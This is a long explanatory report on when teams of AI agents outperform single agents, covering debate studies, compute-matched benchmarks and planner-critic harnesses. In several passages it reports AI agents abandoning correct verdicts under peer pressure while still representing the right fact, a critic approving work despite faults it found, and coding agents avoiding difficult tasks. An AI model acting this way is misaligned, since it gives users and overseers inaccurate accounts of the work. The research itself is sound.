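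The best design also depends on the task. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested 15 settings, from full central control to full decentralisation, and none was best across all tasks. In five of six comparisons, at least one mixed setting beat both extremes. But there were 13 mixed settings and only two extremes, so a mixed setting was more likely to do best by chance.

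### Judging separately before discussing

An orchestrator gets independent judgements only if it collects them before the agents see one another's answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing the other judges' verdicts and short extracts from their reasons. Of 600 programs, 291 had readable verdicts in every round. On these, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

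Discussion also removed the dissent that could have flagged wrong verdicts. At first, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the judges were unanimously wrong about 22. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict because most of the others had approved the program.

Most of this convergence didn't require persuasion. On a slightly smaller set, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6% when judges looked again without seeing each other's verdicts. When judges saw random verdicts instead of real ones, 89.5% of their changes were towards the random majority. Judges disagreed disproportionately often on the programs with unreadable verdicts, so the results best describe the easier cases. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, were also small or old models.

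An external check is most useful before the judges discuss their verdicts. Shu tested this by replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test suite. Before discussion, the replacement could correct the majority's verdict on two programs. After one round of discussion, it changed no verdicts, and only two programs still had a four-to-three split. After two rounds, no four-to-three splits remained, so replacing one vote could not change any verdict.

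Using different models helps less than one might expect, since Shu's seven models still converged. But *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found, in both theory and experiments, that mixing different agents made a group less likely to settle on a shared bias. Different models probably help most while they are still answering separately.

### Arbiters and recorded dissent

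If agents still disagree after discussion, the majority is usually right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. After debate, they were still split two to one on 686, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of these. An arbiter that always recognised when the dissenter was right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

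A real arbiter, GPT-4o, lowered accuracy by 1.37 percentage points. It read each debate and could overturn the majority, which it did correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. The researchers then trained a small statistical model to make the same decision from patterns in the debate, such as whether the dissenter had introduced new arguments. It overturned only 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.71 points. That gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tuned how readily the model overturned majorities on the same questions they used to measure it.

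GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might be a better arbiter. GPT-4o also had only the debate to judge from. An arbiter that can run the program or open the disputed record has a better basis for overruling a majority, just as a reviewer can correct more of a planner's mistakes when it can open the original records.

Appointing an agent to disagree does not reliably improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to oppose the others on a few hidden-profile tasks, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. An appointed opponent objects whether or not it has a reason to, so its objections are less informative than genuine dissent.

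Recording that dissent helps the orchestrator decide what to check. In Shu's first round, the majority was right about 65.3% of the programs where it won by one vote and 85.5% of the others. A developer who can check only some verdicts should start with the close ones.

A record of its earlier answer may also help a dissenting agent hold out. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. One small Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed that some agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found a mistake in its reasoning.

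The team should decide before the run who has the final say. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* requires a design to specify this, either by naming one agent for each kind of decision or by giving a rule for combining answers. It also calls for a policy on persistent disagreement, such as retrying, using a default answer, excluding an agent or stopping. Excluding a persistent dissenter is risky because it may be the only agent with the decisive fact.

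These findings suggest the following procedure, although the studies tested its parts separately and not together:

1. Each agent answers alone, stating its evidence and its criterion. The orchestrator saves these answers where later rounds can't overwrite them.
2. The orchestrator runs any external check on the saved answers.
3. If the answers differ, each agent shares its relevant facts and a reason why the leading answer might be wrong. An agent that changes its answer must name the fact that changed its mind.
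4. If the agents' criteria differ, the orchestrator applies the one in the original request. If the request doesn't settle the matter or their instructions conflict, it asks the person in charge.
5. If the disagreement is about a fact, an arbiter opens the source and decides. If there is no source to open, the majority's answer stands.
6. The final result includes any remaining dissent, with its evidence and what would settle it.

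For the seaside trip, the note might read: "Two agents chose the guesthouse. One objected that the last bus there leaves at 18:30, but the boat doesn't return until 19:00. Check the bus timetable before paying."

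## When several agents beat one

Teams of agents often score higher than a single agent, but they also use more tokens. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate one another's context, exchange messages and summarise their results for handoffs. A single agent might also score higher with 3 to 10 times its usual budget. A fair test therefore gives the single agent and the team the same budget of tokens, steps or money. In such tests, teams have done much better than one agent at financial analysis and much worse at crafting items in a game.

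### What a debate costs in single answers

The simplest way to spend extra tokens without a team is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers independently from one model and taking the most common one. PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), the evaluation method that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposed in 2026, includes a formula for the number of samples that cost as much as a debate. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds. In every round after the first, each agent rereads the question, reads the latest answers of the other *K* − 1 agents and writes a new answer. The equivalent number of samples is

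*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. The first term counts the calls to the model, and the second counts the extra reading.

In a debate with three agents and two rounds, where the question and each answer are 500 tokens long, *r* is 0.5. One sample uses 1,000 tokens, so the first round uses 3,000. In the second round, each agent reads the question and two answers and writes another 500 tokens, for a total of 2,000 tokens per agent and 6,000 for the round. The debate uses 9,000 tokens, or as many as nine samples, and the formula gives the same result: 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9. The fair comparison for this debate is therefore a vote among nine samples, not three. With five agents and three rounds, it is a vote among 35.

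The same counting works for a planner and critic. If the instructions take 500 tokens, a plan 500 and the critic's comments 200, then the first draft uses 1,000 tokens, the criticism 1,200 and the revision 1,700. That round uses 3,900 tokens, almost as many as four independent plans. Voting can't be used to choose among the four, because no two itineraries are likely to be identical. For answers like these, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with independent samples followed by one call that reads them all and selects or combines them. Where an external check exists, the single agent can submit the first plan that passes.

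The formula counts all tokens equally, although providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and it leaves out time. PACE therefore records six resources separately: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, samples and calls to outside tools.

The team and the single agent don't need exactly equal budgets. To credit the team with a gain, a researcher has to show that it beats a single agent with at least as many resources. If a single agent does as well with the same resources or fewer, the team has no advantage. Choi, Zhu and Li's 2025 study of debate shows why this matters. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, five debating agents averaged 71.5% across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 67.0% for one answer. But a vote on the five agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, averaged 74.7%, so the discussion used extra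 tokens and made the results worse.

### Where teams gained and where they lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison, and it covers tasks in which agents use tools. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks. Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts.

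- A *single agent* did everything in one loop.
- *Independent agents* worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.
- A *central orchestrator* divided the work among agents, checked what they returned and combined it.
- In *peer discussion*, agents exchanged messages directly over several rounds.
- A *hybrid* had an orchestrator and also let the agents talk to one another.

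The table shows average success for three of the five. The figures marked "about" follow from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research tasks) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
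| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Peer discussion did slightly better than a single agent on Workbench (66.4%) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team architectures, using a team changed performance by only −0.3%, so there is no useful general answer to whether teams help.

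Financial analysis suited a team because the work splits into questions that different agents can research at the same time. To assess a merger, one agent read regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to research these questions one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

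PlanCraft tasks have no such parts. Kim and colleagues compare how a single agent and an orchestrated team each crafted a diorite wall:

| Step | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "diorite_wall" and gets the recipe, six pieces of diorite in a 2 × 3 pattern | Agent 1 researches the recipe |
| 2 | Moves the diorite to the crafting grid | Agent 2 checks the inventory |
| 3 | Crafts the wall | Agent 3 does the crafting |

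The team's first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes one instant search and every agent can already see the inventory. The orchestrator still had to write instructions for both agents and read their reports, which left fewer tokens in the fixed budget for working out how to craft the item.

On average, a single agent finished in 7.2 turns, independent agents in 11.4, peer discussion in 26.1, an orchestrated team in 27.7 and a hybrid in 44.3. Kim and colleagues report these increases as coordination overheads of 58%, 263%, 285% and 515%. They describe the overhead as messages between agents, but the percentages match the increases in turns, and independent agents exchanged no messages. The average budget was 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. If every architecture used that amount, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the orchestrated team about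 170.

The matching is less exact than it sounds, however. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as an equal maximum number of iterations and in another as an equal number of reasoning tokens. The budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny by current standards. Tasks this short rarely crowd a single agent's context window, so the experiment probably understates the benefit of giving agents separate windows.

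On BrowseComp-Plus, orchestrated teams did better with strong executors and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse, in all three model families. This goes against the common advice, which LangChain also gives, to use a large model for planning and smaller ones for the steps. This result comes from one benchmark, where the executors' searches may matter more than the plan.

### The 45% threshold

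Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results and found that extra agents stopped helping when a single agent already succeeded on about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures to correct, while the cost of coordination stays the same. In the fitted model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when *b* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

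This threshold is only a rough guide. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well below or above 45% even if the second number is exact. The evidence for the second number also weakened when the researchers accounted for results from the same benchmark being similar. The threshold did agree with the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. But a team doesn't always help when a single agent's success rate is below 45%. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent completed 34.4% of tasks, and an orchestrated team completed fewer.

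The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of coordination added very little. The full model still picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from the same six benchmarks used in the fit, and the model's predictions of success rates were much less reliable for a benchmark that had been left out.

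Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now more than a year old. If the threshold is real, current models will pass it on many more tasks, which would make teams less useful for the kinds of tasks agents did in 2025, but still useful for harder ones. The researchers also used the same prompts for every architecture, which makes the experiment fair, but a team might do better with prompts tuned for it.

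### What a 17-fold error means

A much-quoted result from the study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams only 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the tokens in the records of the runs, as a measure of how much extra work mistakes caused when they spread from one agent to another. The figures don't mean that the teams failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as many tasks as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent failed about 53% of tasks.

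They also define a ratio for whole tasks:

error ratio = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

This ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and a single agent on 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. An orchestrator that checks results before combining them seems to keep mistakes from spreading, since independent agents had lower average success than any other architecture. But the improvement in completed tasks is far smaller than one would expect from the drop from 17.2 to 4.4. Those larger figures also had no clear effect on success in the statistical model once the other measurements were included.

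### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and teams of agents the same total budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Each team divided this budget among its members. The questions required linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. The models answered from memory, without tools, so the "single agent" was one call to a model.

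The table gives average accuracy for four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two sets of questions. The parallel roles were two solvers, an agent that extracted facts and a sceptic that looked for pitfalls.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner with workers in sequence | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
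| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Teams led clearly only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either kind of system to reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was three to four points ahead. With larger budgets, debate and parallel roles almost caught up, but the planner with workers in sequence stayed about four points behind. That design is the closest of the four to a planner and executor loop, although it had no tools and no critic that could send work back.

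The budgets didn't include prompts or the messages between agents, so the teams could use more tokens in total. The models didn't have to use their full budgets, and the figures for Gemini's thinking are approximate. When Tran and Kiela removed the cap and tried several versions of Gemini, the single agent usually still did slightly better than the planner with workers in sequence.

The two designs often succeeded on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, both answered 265 of 1,175 questions correctly, only the single agent answered another 124, and only the team answered another 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. A perfect judge choosing between the two would have been right 39% of the time, compared with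 the single agent's 33%. The judge would need a way to recognise the right answer, and running both systems would use twice the budget.

### Why passing messages adds no information

Tran and Kiela explain their results with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. In plain words, rewriting or summarising a text can't add information about the answer that the text didn't contain. Suppose one agent reads a long file and sends a summary to a second agent, which then answers a question. An agent with the whole file could write the same summary and follow the same reasoning. It can therefore do at least as well as the second agent, and may do better by using something the summary left out. If *C* is the full context and *M* is a message made from it, then

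lowest possible error with *C* ≤ lowest possible error with *M*

Like Ao and colleagues' theorem about a central decision maker, this one assumes ideal use of the text and no new information from outside.

A team might therefore catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received, with the thinking budget fixed at 1,000 tokens. The single agent still led when they hid 30% of the words or replaced them with random ones, but the planner with workers in sequence did better at 70%. When they deleted words instead, the single agent kept a small lead at the heaviest level. It also stayed ahead, by a smaller margin than usual, when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.

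The last result matters most for long runs, because a crowded context window is usually full of real but irrelevant text, not random words. The experiment therefore gives evidence that teams tolerate badly corrupted input, but little evidence that splitting up the reasoning overcomes distraction. The added sentences were also far shorter than the history of an hours-long run.

### Nine studies and one experiment

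Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 team configurations from nine published studies and compared them with different kinds of single-agent baseline. Compared with a single agent that was sampled repeatedly or given a matched budget, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and they were no more accurate in 74% of comparisons. Of 123 team results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat a vote among several samples.

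The average does not describe multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Most of the comparisons involve debate, voting or similar ways of answering a question, rather than long tasks that use tools.

The audit also isn't independent of the results above, since its nine studies include Kim and colleagues' and Tran and Kiela's, the only two that matched a budget. Teams were 1.2 points behind in those matched comparisons and 5.1 points behind when compared with repeated samples without a matched budget. The audit omits Kim and colleagues' best result for teams, which came from finance tasks, because it uses only their SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench figures. The nine studies therefore give good reason to distrust a team's victory over a single answer, but a developer can't use them to predict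 how a particular team will do.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debated each of 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% using about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference could be chance, but the experiment makes it unlikely that debate is more than 3.5 points better. Debate also made wrong answers look more certain. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

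The second test was a hidden-profile task. All five agents saw four facts that favoured a decoy, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right choice. Debate found the right choice in 18.2% of cases. A vote among agents with the same partial views found it in 7.7%, but used far fewer tokens. A larger vote that used nearly as many tokens as the debate found it in 1.0%.

Two other results weaken the evidence that communication helped. Agents that received messages about unrelated cases scored 24.8%, better than real debate and about the 25% expected from guessing. The irrelevant messages probably just kept the agents from agreeing on the decoy. A single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the debate. Giving all the facts to one agent, where possible, is far better than asking a team to discuss them. A stronger model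 would probably exchange facts better, as the newest models did in Anthropic's hidden-profile test.

### What these tests leave open about critics

A critic with tools can bring in facts that no agent in the conversation knew, so debate and voting tests don't settle how useful it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this kind of verification as one of three possible sources of a real gain. The other two are evidence divided among agents and models that make different mistakes. The nine studies don't establish a gain from any of the three.

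A fair test should give both sides the same tools. In one comparison in the audit, a team scored 96.5% and its baseline 57.0%, but the two had different access to tools. The tools could account for the entire difference, since a single agent can also run a test suite on its own work. A separate critic's value is the improvement it adds when the single agent has the tests too. On SWE-bench Verified, where Kim and colleagues' single agents could run tests, adding an orchestrator to check the work brought no gain. But the orchestrator was not a dedicated critic, and each configuration had only 20 tasks.

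It can still help to separate the critic from the executor. An agent that has just written some code may test only the cases it thought of while writing it, while a critic with the original requirements and a fresh context window can try others. Anthropic finds that a verification subagent works well across many kinds of task because it can test the finished product without knowing how the main agent built it.

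To prevent superficial checks like those of ChatDev's reviewers, Anthropic recommends requiring a full run of the test suite and trying inputs that should fail. It also says that stronger orchestrators can increasingly judge a subagent's work without a separate critic. This practical advice isn't based on a matched comparison, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy a critic adds for the extra compute it uses.

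### Where a team has an advantage

*Parallel search.* A team can explore more material than fits into one agent's context window. In Claude Research, an early example, a lead agent sends others to search for different parts of an answer. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, while using 3.75 times as many tokens. The comparison didn't match token budgets, and Epoch AI attributes many of the gains of such systems to their extra tokens. It argues that teams are useful because models of the time couldn't have used that many tokens well in a single window. Longer windows and better summaries of past work have since weakened this argument, but have not removed it for searches that run to tens of millions of tokens.

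Working in parallel doesn't always save time. Epoch AI cites a cut of up to 90% in research time for complex queries, compared with making the same tool calls one by one. But Anthropic warns that teams of agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work, and it describes thoroughness as the main benefit.

A subagent with its own context can keep bulky material away from the agent making the decision. In Anthropic's example, a customer reports a faulty product, and the support agent needs the order's status. The full order history is more than 2,000 tokens long, but a subagent can read it and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends this when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear in advance which facts to extract. A database query that returns only the order's status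 would do the same job without a second agent.

Several agents may be needed when no single agent can have all the facts. The facts may belong to different companies, or privacy rules may forbid putting them in one place. The comparison with a fully informed single agent is then irrelevant, because no such agent could exist. The hidden-profile experiments showed a tendency not to share facts, which the team still has to overcome.

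*Independent checking.* Separate agents help most here when they work from different evidence or run on different models.

### A search for security flaws

Anthropic tested whether agents gain from coordinating on a task that divides easily, finding vulnerabilities in software. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and an arbiter decided which were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. Both methods used several agents, so the experiment did not test whether a team beats one agent.

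Counting only vulnerabilities in the core code, Anthropic judged the coordinated and independent agents to be roughly equal in tokens per vulnerability. Across all the code they searched, the coordinated agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability. The independent agents, running the same model, found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per vulnerability. However, about half of the coordinated agents' finds were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look.

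Most of the apparent advantage thus came from more tokens and the freedom to choose where to search. A coordinated group can still make good use of that freedom. The coordinated agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and kept finding new flaws at a steady rate. The independent agents might also have found more if they had been free to search all of the code.

The coordinated group missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible should therefore consider running both methods. This works because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another agent's work, whereas a mistake in the game that Anthropic's agents built together could.

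### Folding subagents into the main loop

According to Anthropic's October 2026 advice on building agents, many companies give each team or type of problem its own subagent, until the system resembles the company's organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone and added delays that customers noticed.

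Anthropic recommends moving many routers, planners and subject specialists back into the main agent. To avoid an enormous prompt covering every subject, it suggests storing the specialist knowledge as "skills", sets of instructions that the agent loads only when it needs them. A search function can likewise load tool descriptions only when needed, so that they don't fill the context window. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than either one huge prompt or a team of subagents, often faster and at lower cost.

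KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the advice, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system. It also describes an organisational cause of failure: each team tests and improves its own subagent, but nobody measures the final result. A subagent can then score better on its own test while the whole system gets worse. Neither account names the customers or gives enough detail to judge how well they had built their original multi-agent systems.

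Anthropic still recommends subagents for verification, for parallel work and for keeping permissions separate. It also recommends them when a single agent's results measurably decline because its context is too full, or when the agent has trouble choosing tools or following conflicting instructions. In a planner and critic loop, it therefore makes more sense to remove the separate planner than the critic.

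Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from an experiment in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer shared a software project. The agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Each agent needed to know why the others had made certain choices, and some of that reasoning was lost at every handoff. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it needs instead of by type of activity. For example, one agent should write both a feature and its tests, while another can research a different market or build a component with an agreed interface.

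### A rule for choosing

These results suggest starting with one agent and adding others only for a reason that a test can confirm.

1. Run one agent with good tools on a sample of real tasks. Record its success rate and its full cost, including retries. If it succeeds on more than about half, expect less from a team.
2. Estimate what the team would cost and give the single agent that much. It can think longer, produce several answers, or try again until an external check passes.
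3. If it still fails too often, read the failures. Too much material to search calls for parallel agents, and a crowded window for a subagent that returns a short report. Facts that must stay apart call for an agent on each side. Errors that nobody notices call for a critic with tools. If none of these fits, improve the prompt or the model.
4. Keep steps together when they share a budget, a changing state or many small decisions. Split the work only where a short handoff can carry everything the next agent needs.
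5. Add one role at a time, with the same tools for both sides. Keep the role only if the larger system beats the single agent at equal cost. On 100 tasks, a lead of five percentage points could easily be chance.

If the extra cost doesn't matter, a team of agents can be worthwhile even if it doesn't beat a single agent on the same budget. A company looking for dangerous security flaws may gladly pay ten times as much to find a few more. It should still check whether ten times as many independent attempts by a single agent would find them too.

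The seaside trip needs only one agent. Its prices and timetables fit easily into one context window, and every choice affects the same €600 budget, so a spreadsheet would help more than a second planner. A company booking 200 separate trips could give each traveller an agent, because a change to one itinerary would rarely affect another.

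## Planner and critic loops that ran for hours or days

Most controlled tests of agent teams use tasks that take minutes. Evidence about runs of hours or days comes mainly from developers describing systems they built. Each account covers one or a few runs, so it can't establish how often a design works, but it can show where the runs got stuck and what people did about it.

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of a planner and critic loop. In it, Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system that builds complete applications from a short request. Its three agents are a planner, an executor (the "generator") and a critic (the "evaluator").

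### From one sentence to 16 features

Rajasekaran added the planner because an earlier version of the system needed a detailed specification from the user, and added the critic because that version's applications often looked impressive but had bugs.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Its instructions are to be ambitious about features and to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them.
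2. The executor picks the next feature and proposes what it will build and how to test it. The critic reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. Anthropic calls this agreement a sprint contract, a sprint being one stage of the work.
3. The executor writes the code, reviews it and hands it over.
4. The critic uses the running application as a customer would, through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It also checks the database and the server's responses.
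5. The critic grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the executor gets detailed comments.

Separate minimums prevent an attractive design from making up for a broken feature. The contract is needed because the specification is too general to test. "A level editor" could mean almost anything, so for the third sprint of one project the two agents agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. They agreed before any code existed, so they couldn't fit the criteria to what the executor had built. The contract would still omit any requirement that both agents overlooked.

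That project began with a one-sentence request for a retro video game maker with level and character editors and a mode for playing the result. The planner turned this into a plan for 16 features over ten sprints, including animation, music and links for sharing finished games.

The critic's comments were specific enough to act on. For example, the critic found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user began and ended the drag. The code for filling the area existed, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly. The critic also found that the Delete key did nothing because the program required two selections and a click made only one. For this bug, it gave the line number and a corrected condition.

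### Over 20 times the cost

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives these figures:

| System | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls |
| Planner, executor and critic | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with some faults |

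The larger system's game worked, although a character overlapped with the platform it landed on and one level had a wall too high to jump over. In the single agent's version, the code connecting the characters to the game was broken.

This was not a matched comparison. For $200, the single agent could have made 22 attempts, or spent hours testing and repairing its first one. If told to play the game before finishing, it might have discovered that the controls did nothing. Each system ran only once on this request, and Rajasekaran, who built the larger system, judged both results. The loop produced a working game where one cheap attempt did not, but we can't conclude that it needed three agents to do so.

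### Making the critic stricter

In early runs, the critic found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious uses of each feature. Rajasekaran went through several rounds of reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong and changing its instructions before the grading was reasonable. Even then the critic missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took several clicks to reach.

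This tuning took human effort that the $200 doesn't include. Rajasekaran still found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make an executor critical of its own work.

An earlier experiment tested the executor and critic on web page design, where no test suite can determine whether the work is good. The critic graded each design on coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. Coherence and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. Rajasekaran also gave the critic examples with detailed scores to bring its judgments closer to a person's.

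Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off with room for improvement left. Later versions were usually better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of the run.

Stopping as soon as progress slows is risky, though. In one run, the ninth round produced a polished but conventional page for a fictional Dutch art museum. In the tenth, the executor abandoned that design and built a three-dimensional gallery, with paintings on the walls and doorways leading from room to room. A strict limit on rounds could have ended the run before the tenth.

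Some of the improvement came from the grading criteria themselves rather than from the critic's feedback. Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and even the first version, which the critic had not yet seen, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria. Their wording could also do harm, as when the phrase "museum quality" made the designs resemble one another.

### Removing parts as models improved

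Developers add parts to a harness to make up for a model's weaknesses, so a better model can make some of those parts unnecessary. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish near its context limit, so Anthropic's harness replaced it with a fresh agent that received notes. Opus 4.5 mostly did not rush, so Rajasekaran dropped the replacements and let each agent continue in one session, with automatic summaries of its earlier work.

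The six-hour system was still slow and expensive. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify it by cutting many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and with it the executor no longer needed sprints and could build an application coherently for over two hours.

The planner stayed because without it the executor started coding at once and produced fewer features. It wrote one specification at the start and didn't have to coordinate anyone afterwards, so it added little overhead. Keeping it therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's later advice to fold many planners back into the main agent.

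The critic now ran at the end of the whole build instead of after each sprint, and its value depended on the task. Opus 4.6 could reliably do many things that had been difficult for Opus 4.5, and checking those wasted money. The critic still found important faults in work near the limit of the model's ability. A developer therefore has to reconsider whether to use a critic for each new model and each kind of task.

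Rajasekaran tested the simplified system with a request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70, divided as follows in the published figures:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First criticism | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
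| Second criticism | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third criticism | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The critic accounted for only 8% of the cost, but the two further builds after its comments cost another $42.77. A critic that reports nonexistent faults can therefore waste far more money than it costs to run.

The critic found real faults in this run. In its first review, it reported that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels, although the specification called for both. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The finished program was far from professional, but Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it. The critic couldn't judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear. There was no single-agent run for comparison this time, so we know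 that the system cost $124 but not what the planner and critic added.

### Cursor's move from equal agents to planners

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used far more agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes projects with hundreds of agents working at once. Cursor's developers initially thought a plan made in advance would be too rigid, so they gave every agent the same status. Agents read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task.

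Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. The developers then removed the locks and had the software reject an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes for long periods, and no agent took responsibility for finishing a whole feature.

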